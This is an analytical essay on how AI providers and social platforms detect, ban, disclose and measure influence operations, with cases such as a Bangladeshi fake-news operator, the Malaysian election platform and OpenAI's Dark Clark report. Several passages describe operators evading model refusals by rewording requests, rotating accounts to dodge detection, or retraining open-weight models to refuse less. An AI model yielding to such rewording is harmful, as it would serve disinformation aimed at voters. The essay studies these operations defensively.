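Even after an organization closes, its staff may keep running influence operations. The Internet Research Agency shut down in 2023. Three years later, Meta removed a Russian network of 41 accounts, pages and groups with about 64,600 followers, and reported that some of the people behind it had been suspected of links to the agency.

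### When a model provider bans an operator

Anthropic and OpenAI can sometimes intervene before an operation has found an audience. But a ban only stops further use of their models, and the operators keep whatever the models have already produced.

The Bangladeshi fake-news operation shows that an operator's output can remain after the accounts are removed. One person in the Gaibandha district ran the operation and rotated among 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection, so the total does not mean that Anthropic caught the operator 29 times. The accounts produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. The stories became videos for rural supporters of the Awami League, some of whom could not read well. In internal messages, the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

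The operator had also written software that scheduled YouTube uploads weeks or months ahead. Videos already in the queue could appear after Anthropic had closed all of the operator's accounts. Stopping them was up to YouTube, which is one reason Anthropic shared its findings with the platforms involved. Since Claude could not generate images, the operator had probably taken the image prompts to other companies' models and would have known of alternatives to Claude.

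In the Malaysian case, the operators kept software as well as text. They used Claude to build a system that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, often on race, religion and royalty. A ban would not have deleted any code they had saved, though it would have made it harder to use Claude to repair or improve the system.

Before Anthropic removed the account, Claude had flagged one invented dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operators responded to such refusals by softening their wording. Similarly, when Claude refused to name real people as militants, the Russian operator in the Central African Republic attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

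A user may learn from a refusal only which words to avoid, then resubmit the request in more innocuous wording for the same purpose. A provider that keeps a record of the refusal can interpret the new request in light of the old one, unless the user has switched to a new account. Anthropic addresses that problem by looking for the operation's habits across accounts.

The Chinese campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The user's later status report covered five of the plan's six themes, leaving out only the positive comments about Inner Mongolia. None of the memes and comments that OpenAI found online appeared to come from its models. The campaign still did badly. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv, a site for artists, had 108 views, and the videos on one YouTube channel had no more than four each.

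The teams could also turn to open-weight models. According to the user's reports, they had experimented with some, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Once someone downloads such a model, its developer cannot refuse their requests, ban them or recall the copy, and a skilled user can retrain the model to refuse less. This approach would suit an organization with hundreds of staff better than a lone operator with little money or technical skill.

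When an operator uses a rival company's hosted model, that company can still investigate and ban them. One user who wrote pro-Russian articles about Africa asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI could see only part of that user's work, and Google another part.

The Chinese user kept using ChatGPT to polish reports even though local models were available, so a ban can still take away quality or convenience that an operator values.

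### Ban now or keep watching

An immediate ban limits what an operation can do, but the operators then know they have been found. In 2018, Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, said the company preferred to keep investigating a sophisticated group for as long as it was learning something new, and then remove the network. It could remove amateurs sooner because it expected to find them again if they came back.

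Facebook set this preference aside when a person was in danger, so it would act at once if it suspected that someone had broken into an account to find a target's location. An approaching event could lead Facebook either to act sooner or to wait. It removed the 32 pages and accounts it announced in July 2018 sooner than it otherwise might have because an event was coming up. In other cases it might wait until shortly before an event, so that the operators would have no time to rebuild.

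In *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Gleicher (2018) wrote that Facebook had investigated some campaigns for many months, partly because law enforcement agencies often had investigations of their own. The posts stay up while the platform waits. *No Easy Way Out* cites research in which delayed removal of Facebook content had little effect, because users had mostly finished engaging with it by then. A long investigation may help prevent the next campaign, but it will do little to reduce engagement with older posts.

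Model providers also have to choose between removing an account and watching it, but the harm from watching is different. A platform that watches leaves the posts in public view, while a model provider that watches may let its own product keep writing them. The provider can reduce that harm by refusing individual requests and leaving the account open, although each refusal gives the user a hint about what the provider has detected.

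OpenAI learned a great deal in the Takaichi case because the user could still use ChatGPT after the first refusal. Without the internal reports the user later asked ChatGPT to edit, OpenAI would have known about a plan but might never have found the hashtag, the memes or the wider effort against dissidents. OpenAI did not say that it had left the account open on purpose. ChatGPT mostly helped edit reports in that period, which was fairly minor compared with writing the attacks themselves.

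But the reports described real people whom the teams were harassing, sometimes by approaching their families or employers. This is close to the kind of danger that Facebook would not wait to act on. Continued monitoring is easier to defend if the company uses what it learns to warn the targets. It is harder to defend for an operation like the Bangladeshi one, which used the model to mass-produce false stories in batches that were easy to recognize. Another month of watching might have revealed a few more channels, but it would also have let the operation produce many more stories.

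### What publication teaches the operators

After a takedown, operators can see which accounts have disappeared, so they learn little from a published list of them. They learn more from a description of how the company found the accounts. Stamos wrote in 2018 that Facebook had expected the Internet Research Agency to evolve once the company named it, and that operators generally improve their techniques after exposure.

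Operators may also learn from public reports about other operations. In 2023, Meta noticed that the Chinese operation Spamouflage resembled Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted on obscure forums and rarely found an audience. Both had used a combination of sites, including a British student forum, that investigators had rarely or never seen in other operations. Meta suggested that the Chinese operators might have read reports about the Russian ones, but it did not know whether they had.

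Publishing details of an operation also helps defenders. Public reporting led Meta to the Spamouflage network, and Meta then published some of the operation's distinctive headlines, such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19", so that others could search for them. A misspelled headline can lead them to material that is already online, even if the operators avoid such errors in later posts.

Anthropic published the name of a Bangladeshi operator's software and the exact size of its batches, both of which the operator could change in minutes. That does little harm if Anthropic's detection relies on other habits of the operator that the company has not disclosed. Companies can publish traces that help others find an operation while withholding the signals they expect to use again.

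Exposure may even help a contractor find work. A Lawfare podcast interview with Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar who studied leaked documents about Doppelganger, described a feedback loop in which the belief that a threat is huge helps to make it significant. A firm like the Social Design Agency could show a client an alarming Western report as proof of its influence. Such a report is less useful to the firm if it also says, as Meta's did, that real people were not amplifying the operation's accounts.

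## What companies disclose and what they leave out

The public learns about most takedowns from the company that carried them out, and that company chooses which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail. Selective disclosure means publishing some cases and not others, by criteria outsiders cannot see. It can give a misleading overall picture even if every report is accurate.

Companies began publishing information about influence operations under political pressure, and they published little where the pressure was weak. In 2017, a Russian operation targeted the French presidential election with methods very similar to those used in the US a year earlier. French lawmakers did not investigate it the way Congress investigated the American operation. François and douek found that no platform had released detailed information about it, so French researchers had no public examples to study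 before the country's 2022 election.

### Four platforms' reports in 2021

By August 2021, four platforms were reporting on influence operations regularly or semi-regularly. François and douek compared their reporting, using campaign counts from Disinfodex, a public database of such disclosures.

| | Campaigns disclosed by August 31, 2021 | Frequency | Description of each campaign | Data released |
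|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 157 | Monthly | Short summary, number of accounts, pages and groups, sometimes screenshots | Datasets for selected research groups |
| Google | 65 | Quarterly, with monthly updates | A sentence or two on size and origin, sometimes the topic | None |
| Twitter | 38 | Irregular | Announcement with each addition to the archive | Accounts and posts, with some details encoded in the public version and the full version available to researchers on request |
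| Reddit | 3 | Quarterly | Highlights in a general security report | Usernames and their scores on the site |

Facebook disclosed about four times as many campaigns as Twitter, but that ratio doesn't reliably measure how many campaigns each platform had or how well it found them. Twitter's archive covered only state-linked operations, while Facebook's reports also covered private ones. The counts can also differ because some campaigns use a single platform, and two companies may investigate the same campaign months apart. Twitter released far more about each case. Researchers could read everything a network in its archive had posted, while Google never published even a sample post.

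Regular reports lead readers to expect that a company will publish whatever it finds. Facebook encouraged this by promising information about "all networks we take down" in a given month, though nobody outside the company could check. Twitter made no such promise, and the long gap in its archive in 2021 did not mean it had found nothing. François and douek note that during the gap it acted against NAEBC, a small Russia-linked campaign, but did not add it to the archive.

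The companies also abandoned some kinds of disclosure without explanation. In 2017, Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr briefly notified users who had interacted with Russian accounts, but by 2021 no major platform did this routinely. In October 2020, Facebook published what it called the first in a series of reports on deceptive behavior that fell outside its main category, but a year later it had not published a second.

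Twitter's releases ended soon after Musk bought the company. On October 26, 2022, the day before the sale, it gave researchers data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. DiResta, whose team analyzed the data, reports that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets (84%) had received no likes. When X announced nearly four years later that it had found a Chinese bot farm, she called it the company's first public takedown in years.

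### How a label decides what the public learns

François and douek argue that these reporting systems can influence enforcement itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. The categories are vague and overlap. One network can break the rules on influence operations, spam, harassment and medical misinformation, and the company decides which rule to apply.
2. That decision determines how much the public learns. An influence operation gets its own description, and perhaps example posts and data. A spam network only adds to a total.
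3. A company therefore has a reason to choose a label for the publicity it brings. It can call an embarrassing network spam, or call a routine one an influence operation to look vigilant.
4. The companies that disclose the most also receive the most criticism, which rewards the others for staying silent.

The platforms' response to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, shows how flexible the categories are. In 2020, Twitter removed QAnon accounts for coordinated harmful activity, Facebook treated the movement as a dangerous organization, and YouTube expanded its rules on hate and harassment. The companies did not report on this enforcement in the detail they gave influence operations.

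On the day of the 2020 US election, YouTube removed several popular videos that broadcast fake results. It had no rule against false claims of victory, so it classified the videos as spam and gave no further explanation. The classification may have been reasonable, but it meant that YouTube's figures recorded a decision about election falsehoods only as spam removals.

Platforms also had a strong incentive to use the more visible label that year, because they won praise for uncovering more operations, and uncovering them sooner, than in 2016. But nobody knew how many operations existed in total, so the higher count could have come from better detection, more operations, or companies applying the label more freely.

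Facebook and Twitter faced criticism for not acting sooner against the network linked to Turning Point USA, while Google, which had disclosed nothing, escaped it. Parler and Gab, two lightly moderated platforms, refused to remove influence operations that researchers had reported to them, yet Facebook and Twitter still received most of the scrutiny.

This account of the companies' motives and opportunities is convincing, but it does not prove that any company mislabeled a network to avoid attention. An automated spam filter may catch a network before the investigators who write the reports see it, and outsiders cannot distinguish that from a decision to hide the case. Testing the argument requires evidence from inside the companies.

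### Honduras, Kashmir and the Pentagon

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, provided some of that evidence. She found that people running the page of Honduras's president, Juan Orlando Hernández, also controlled hundreds of fake pages that made his posts look popular. According to internal documents that the Guardian described in April 2021, she reported this in August 2018 and Facebook took almost a year to act. A similar case in Azerbaijan took more than a year. The Guardian found that Facebook responded faster in the US and in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Poland.

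Facebook told the Guardian that it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities, and said it had removed more than 100 networks in many parts of the world, about half of them domestic. That record is compatible with Zhang's account, since a company can remove 100 networks and still leave another in place for a year. François and douek cite the Guardian's reporting as part of their evidence that geography and public relations affect what platforms investigate.

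Facebook disclosed the Honduran case when it removed the network in July 2019. It reported that it had caught people who worked on the government's social media, but not that one of its own employees had identified the problem 11 months earlier.

Facebook reportedly did not disclose one takedown in India. The Washington Post reported in September 2023 that the company's investigators had found fake accounts run by the Indian Army's Chinar Corps, which operates in Kashmir. The accounts praised the army and attacked Kashmiri journalists. Executives in India resisted removing them because they feared angering the government and exposing local employees to prosecution. According to the Post, Facebook removed the accounts after a dispute of about a year but did not publish its usual report. Meta responded that it enforced its rules globally.

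This case fits François and douek's argument better than any other, although it rests largely on the Post's unnamed sources. The investigators apparently had no doubt about the category, but the company departed from its normal practice because of who the operator was. Twitter, by contrast, gave Stanford researchers data on 1,198 accounts from what appears to be the same operation. In a 2022 analysis, the researchers noted similarities to the Chinar Corps' own messaging but did not attribute the network to the corps.

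The companies have also exposed operations linked to their own government. In August 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analyzed accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for promoting pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter listed the US and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin. That November, Meta linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military.

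These disclosures are evidence against the idea that American companies expose only America's rivals, but they came late. In December 2022 the Intercept reported that Twitter had exempted a group of accounts from its spam and abuse filters in 2017 at the request of US Central Command. The report drew on internal emails that the Intercept was able to read at Twitter after Musk's takeover. Some of the accounts later hid their military connection, and Twitter left them online for years. Twitter had not included the exemption or the reason for the delay in its disclosures.

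A French case shows that a government may help expose one influence operation while running another. Facebook removed a network run by people associated with the French military. The network targeted audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic and focused on Russian activity there. Politico then revealed that the French government had been emailing Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa. François and douek point out that informal tips like these do not appear in platforms' reports on government requests, which typically count only formal legal orders. The evidence against the Russians may well have been sound, but readers could not tell that it came from a competitor of the Russians.

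### Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

Model providers have adopted the platforms' habit of publishing case studies. OpenAI has published more of them than Anthropic, whose reports are longer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Roughly every four months from October 2024 to June 2026, then in August 2026 and, with the report on Dark Clark, in October 2026 | March, August and November 2025, then September 2026 |
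| Influence cases | Four in February 2026, two in June, one in August, at least two in October (Dark Clark and the fake Iranian journalists) | One in March 2025, nine in September 2026 |
| Reason for choosing cases | None given in the June and August 2026 reports | "Most notable and novel" activity |
| Threat indicators | Screenshots and some named websites or channels, but no list in June or August 2026 | Lists of accounts, domains or other traces for most of the nine cases |
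| Public dataset of an operation's posts | None in the June or August 2026 reports | None in the September 2026 report |

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team described misuse of Gemini by country instead of by case, and reported that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of all use by influence operators. Readers cannot get a proportion like this from a handful of case studies, though it covers only the operators Google recognized.

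Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse", which limits what anyone can conclude from them. For example, Anthropic lists influence sold as a service among its trends, and two of the nine operations involved a working advertising or marketing firm. But a firm running 70 fake news sites is more novel than a person writing a few deceptive comments a day, so commercial operators could fill much of the report even if they make up a small share of the accounts Anthropic bans.

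Anthropic's categories overlap, much as the platforms' do. One of its surveillance cases involved S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Besides profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, the operator created more than 255 synthetic accounts and had Claude write posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic said this violated its ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior as well as its surveillance rules. A second surveillance case, aimed at Uyghurs, included plans for a bot network to attack journalists. Someone counting influence operations by section heading would get nine and miss both cases. A careful reader can find the overlap because Anthropic described it openly, which the platforms did not do when they counted a network as spam.

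The long gap between Anthropic's reports makes it hard to judge how quickly the company discloses cases. The September report covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but Anthropic seldom says when it banned the accounts in an influence case, so one case may be nine months old and another a few weeks old. OpenAI's single-case report on the International Burke Institute came out sooner. OpenAI published it on August 25, and it described the institute's website as it looked on July 17.

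In its report on LKM Company, the French advertising agency, Anthropic listed a sample of the fake news sites with their matching X accounts and the identifier of the shared installation that connected them. It said the full list was available separately. In the Burke Institute report, OpenAI named the institute and two of the dozen or so Telegram channels, and explained its reasoning with screenshots. The screenshots help a reader judge the case but are less useful to an investigator who wants to search another service for hundreds of accounts.

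None of the nine influence operations Anthropic has disclosed originated in the US, nor did any of the campaigns in OpenAI's June and August reports. This could reflect who misuses the models, how the companies detect misuse, or which cases they choose to publish. OpenAI presents its threat reporting as part of an effort to build "democratic AI" and counter authoritarian governments, which would make a Chinese operation a more natural choice to publish than an American one, though the company has also published other kinds of cases, including comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. The published cases don't show whether either company has ever banned an operation linked to the US government, a reasonable question after the Pentagon-linked accounts on Twitter and Facebook.

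### OpenAI, X and the data center debate

In 2026, two companies that depend on data centers published findings about Chinese accounts that criticized data centers. The subject was already contentious. On June 5, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups were blaming China and others for a wave of hostile posts. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported that the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was backing a huge data center in Utah, had accused two local organizations of working for the Chinese government, which both denied. Tax documents for one of them showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to its revenue over the previous decade.

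OpenAI published its report five days later. It called the first of the two Chinese networks it described "Data Center Bandwagon". The people running the network gave ChatGPT a regional newspaper's coverage of an auction in which an electricity grid operator buys future generating capacity, and asked for comic strips about the rising prices. They posted the results on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction. They also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, a more traditional focus. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on one dissident, Li Ying, known as Teacher Li.

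The second network, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons that criticized American trade and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked this network to X accounts whose supposed owners complained that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both subjects, but its evidence was stronger for the data center posts, where it had the operators' instructions and matching content on X. It had no matching text for the complaints about stolen data, because its models had apparently written none of them. It relied instead on the public behavior of the accounts that posted them, which is fair evidence of coordination. Those accounts repeatedly promoted the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and members of both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts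 that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

OpenAI also called the complaints "entirely false". Fake accounts can repeat a true claim, so the evidence of coordination does not show that the complaints were false. OpenAI is probably the only party that could know whether anyone had taken its users' data, and it also has the most to lose from admitting that someone had. An outside security review would have been more persuasive than its own denial.

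In other respects, OpenAI reported facts that did not help its case. It found little or no engagement with most of the posts, and no sign that they had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes Nimmo telling reporters that "the debate existed already". His emphasis on this point suggests that OpenAI was not trying to dismiss its critics as Chinese dupes.

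X disclosed much less. On August 27, it announced that its safety team had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X published screenshots but did not name the accounts or the operator. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) could not establish what X had done about the bot farm, and X did not answer Axios' questions. Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that rely on data centers.

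Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the missing information. Using a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended X accounts, he searched for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and thought X had probably suspended them before anyone could follow them.

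His check started from a single hashtag and covered 59 accounts, fewer than a third of the 200. Some of the others may have done better. But it suggests that the campaign X announced in late August, without saying when it took place, lasted a few days in January. The hashtag also matches the one in OpenAI's report, and DiResta thinks the two companies probably found some of the same network. Readers who saw the two announcements, nearly three months apart, could easily have counted two campaigns.

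Chris Stewart, a former member of the House Intelligence Committee who now runs a nonprofit promoting AI safeguards, told the Deseret News (2026) that "it's not just 200; it's probably 200,000". X had not said what the other 199,800 accounts posted about, so its announcement neither supported his figure nor ruled it out. Genuine opposition was also widespread. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points from the winter.

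DiResta compares this with the period after 2016, when some people on the American left dismissed genuine opponents as Russian bots. She supports removing the Chinese network, because failed operations are worth disrupting before they build credibility. But she objects that X published a number large enough to cause alarm without the information needed to interpret it.

### When operators want to be exposed

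Some operators want companies and journalists to write about them because the coverage can convince people that manipulation is everywhere, whether or not the operation has achieved anything. This tactic is known as perception hacking. The Internet Research Agency tried it around the 2018 US midterm elections. In a manifesto published online, it claimed to control the voting and counting systems and told Americans that "your vote has zero value". François and douek judge that the operation appeared to be designed for exposure. The agency didn't need a large following if news organizations repeated its claims.

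X's announcement about the data center posts had an effect similar to perception hacking, though nothing suggests that the people behind the posts wanted X to expose them. Many more people learned that China was trying to influence the debate than saw the attempt. Stan reports that X's post about the bot farm had 3.2 million views, while the accounts Linvill found had no measurable audience.

A company could avoid this by reporting an operation's audience in the same sentence as its number of accounts. That is better than saying nothing about failed operations. If companies left those out, the public would hear only about the successful ones and get an exaggerated idea of how well such campaigns work, and companies could more easily hide inconvenient cases.

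News coverage can undo this precaution. François and douek describe a predictable cycle in which a platform finds a campaign, selected researchers analyze it, and journalists overlook how few people it reached and write exciting headlines. Axios put "secretly fueling" in its August headline, although its article described real opposition and noted that the campaigns OpenAI found in June had failed to catch on. A company cannot control the headlines, but it can put the audience figure where reporters will see it.

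### What a fuller report would contain

Each item below would have prevented or exposed a particular failure.

| Item | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The number of operations removed but not described, and the reason for choosing the published ones | Twitter left NAEBC out of its archive; Anthropic's nine cases are untypical by its own account |
| The rule the company enforced, and any others the network broke | YouTube counted fake election results as spam |
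| Dates of the first internal warning, the removal and the publication | Facebook waited almost a year in Honduras; X apparently announced a January campaign in August |
| Any exemption, or any delay for political or business reasons | Twitter exempted accounts for US Central Command; Facebook reportedly stalled over the Indian Army |
| The source of the tip, including a government's own interest | France reported Russian operations while people linked to its military ran a competing one |
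| A list of accounts and websites, or a way for researchers to obtain it | X named no accounts, so Linvill had to work from a hashtag in a screenshot |
| The audience, and how much of the network posted on the subject in question | Stewart turned 200 accounts into 200,000 |
| The company's own stake in the subject | OpenAI and X both reported on critics of an industry they belong to |
| Links to other companies' reports on the same network | OpenAI and X probably described some of the same accounts separately |

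Disclosing some of these items carries risks. Naming a source can endanger a person or end a government's cooperation, and a list of accounts may include real people whom the company flagged by mistake. Twitter reduced the risk to those people by encoding some details in its public archive and giving the full version only to researchers who asked for it. A model provider has another problem because its best evidence is private conversations. It could still release the public posts it matched to its model's output, as Twitter once released tweets.

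Companies could disclose other information with little downside. For example, Anthropic could publish the number of influence operations it banned but did not describe, broken down by country, without revealing anything about how it found them.

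## Measuring reach, effect and enforcement

Companies that report on influence operations often blur four quantities:

| Quantity | What it would tell the public | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Activity removed | How many accounts, pages or posts the company took down | The company's own records |
| Audience reached | How many real people saw the material | Views, likes, shares and press coverage |
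| Minds changed | What people thought or did because of the operation | Surveys and experiments with a comparison group |
| Share caught | What fraction of all operations the company found | The total number of operations, which nobody knows |

A network's activity can be a poor predictor of its audience. The six networks in Twitter's October 2022 data posted 705,864 tweets, but only 113,531 received even one like. Counting all the tweets makes the networks look about six times as large as counting only the liked ones.

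Even 113,531 may be too many, because operators like and share their own posts. OpenAI reported that in a Chinese-origin operation it named Nine-emdash Line, other accounts in the network often supplied the only replies and reposts. But people also read tweets without liking them, so some of the other 592,333 probably had readers.

Audience size and effect are just as easy to confuse. EU DisinfoLab, a research group that studies disinformation, asks whether to judge impact by online reach, real-world outcomes, or changes in attitudes and behavior. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) takes the strictest position, that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by comparing behavior with what it would probably have been without the operation. It treats view counts and network maps as useful only to the extent that they help with that comparison. An investigator who has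 just found 50 fake accounts can rarely make it, and needs another way to decide how serious the case is.

### Nimmo's six categories

In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo proposed rating an operation by how far its content spreads. The categories depend on how many platforms and communities (roughly, groups of users who mostly follow one another) the content reaches, and on who repeats it. He wanted a method that relied on observable evidence, that others could replicate, and that investigators could use as soon as they identified an operation. It lets them compare operations without measuring changes in people's behavior.

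| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify the content outside social media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

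The scale does not count viewers, so a video that ten million people from many communities watch only on TikTok belongs in Category Two, while a false story that one presidential candidate repeats belongs in Category Five. Nimmo gave prominent people this weight because they can bring an operation to new audiences. The last category, Six, combines very different operations, since it includes both those that change a government's policy and those that call for violence but are ignored.

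### Recent ratings against the definitions

Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases from September 2026. Most of its ratings fit Nimmo's definitions, but some don't:

| Operation | Anthropic's rating and reason | Rating under Nimmo's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | One: fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| LKM's news sites | Two: its own sites and matching accounts, no breakout | Two |
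| Malaysian election platform | Two: several platforms, no breakout into real communities | Two |
| Mojahedin network | Two: its own media outlets and amplifying accounts | Two, if its broadcasters count as its own channels |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Three: matching videos on several channels and platforms | Two, unless the videos reached separate communities |
| Three Iranian institutions | Three: several platforms, with sympathetic channels sharing the content | Two or Three, depending on who followed those channels |
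| UAE-linked network | Three: activity on several platforms | Two or Three, depending on the communities reached |
| Central African Republic | Four: daily radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four, because of the local outlets |

The Bangladeshi and Malaysian operations both used several platforms, and Anthropic found no wider audience for either. Both look like Category Two, but Anthropic put the Bangladeshi one a category higher, citing only the number of platforms and channels. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the videos, so unrelated people may have run some of them and shown the videos to new communities, but it reported no evidence of that.

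OpenAI uses a similar shortcut, describing Category One as activity on one platform without breakout, and Category Two as activity on several platforms with no breakout or minimal engagement. Platforms are easier to count than communities, whose boundaries are a matter of judgment. But if a company ignores communities, an operator can move up the scale just by opening accounts on another service.

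Radio and television broadcasts are not evidence that mainstream media picked up an operation if the stations belong to the operation itself. The Mojahedin network distributed its material through satellite and shortwave radio and broadcast television, but Anthropic did not treat this as a breakout because the group owned these outlets. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic also relied on its own station, Radio Lengo Songo, which Anthropic says the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded. Local news outlets also carried that operation's material, which is better evidence of mainstream pickup if those outlets were independent.

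Content can reach a large audience without spreading beyond where it first appeared. Anthropic found the widest real reach where state media distributed the content, but it did not assign a category on the scale to the four accounts that wrote for Russian state outlets. The scale was designed for content that starts small and spreads, but content from these outlets, such as a caption on a television channel, starts with the outlet's existing viewers or listeners.

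The facts behind a rating are sometimes unclear. In its list of trends, Anthropic says it observed ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But in its account of the UAE-linked operation, which wrote such testimony, it says it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. Both statements can be true if someone gave the speech but Anthropic does not know who listened. Still, a speech to a UN body is harder to dismiss than a post on X, and Anthropic should have explained how the speech affected the rating.

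Ratings can also be wrong because investigators take an operation's own publicity too seriously. In October 2024, OpenAI placed Stop News, an operation that ran an outlet called Newstop Africa, in Category Three, largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships" with other organizations. OpenAI (2025) later re-examined the audience and found that the outlet's main X account had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

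Some operations do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but not those that build relationships or settle into a community. In the Mojahedin case, for example, an operator had an AI agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts. The operation also sent a fabricated headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Thirty people would be a very small audience on X, but these contacts trusted the man they thought was writing to them.

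Besides spread, the paper proposes measuring both integration into communities and individual conversations between people and AI. These are sensible additions, but outsiders would have trouble observing either, and one of the main advantages of Nimmo's scale is that it relies on what outsiders can observe.

### How much of Dark Clark rests on the operators' word

Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI placed in Category Five. Huo reports that the rating reflected a public response from a political figure, at the end of a chain that began in Peru. The evidence for each step differs:

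| Step | What the operators reported | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In May 2026, a fake email from Lima's education authority told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera | They sent it | None made public |
| Schools held the events | Some did, and sent back photographs | The Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event |
| Newspapers covered the story | They placed articles in Peru and Poland | OpenAI found matching articles |
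| A Polish member of the European Parliament reacted | Their story caused the reaction | The reaction was public |

Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish report on the school event, the far-right politician suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. Anyone can check that this happened, but the claim that Dark Clark caused the event rests mainly on the operators' reports to their superiors.

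Those reports need checking because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the operators claimed credit for a false story about Argentine president Javier Milei buying Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence network. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators were boasting falsely or whether the claims were a sign that Dark Clark belonged to Politology.

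A school in Lima might conceivably have chosen Bandera without any email, in which case the operators would have been reporting someone else's event as their own. That is less likely because few Peruvians had heard of him, and an email in the name of a local education authority would explain the school's choice. Still, OpenAI has stronger evidence of how far the story spread than of who started it.

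The connection is firmer for some of Dark Clark's other fakes. The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings and to create supposedly leaked documents, some of which circulated online, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Johnson describes fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians, and a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Lupa Media reported on the video in March. Fact-checks and official denials like the one in Bolivia are independent evidence that a story circulated, though not that people believed it.

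Dark Clark would probably have rated a Four for these fakes without the Peruvian case. That case could even support a Six, since a school that holds an event because of a forged email has taken a "concrete action". Five is a reasonable compromise, but it reflects one successful story among many efforts and does not mean that opinion of Ukraine fell in Peru or Poland.

OpenAI handled the Iranian case better by giving it two ratings. It rated the articles by fake journalists a Four and the batches of social media comments, which drew few reactions, a Two. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure measures the outlet's audience, not how many people read the articles. Huo reports that one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American website. Anyone can publish there without review, so an article's appearance there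 doesn't show that an editor accepted it. The Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 articles by four of the personas, is a more convincing example of a breakout.

OpenAI says the 30 operations it has exposed since 2024 show that placing content in real media tends to reach more people than running fake accounts. This is plausible, since newspapers, unlike new accounts, already have readers. But if OpenAI judged reach by the Breakout Scale, part of the result follows from the scale's definitions, because media coverage moves an operation to Category Four however few people read it.

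### What persuasion studies can measure

The best evidence on whether influence operations on social platforms change minds comes from the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2023) draws on repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users during the campaign and on the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. It compares how views changed among users who were more and less exposed to the Russian posts.

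Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent was exposed to about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of it.

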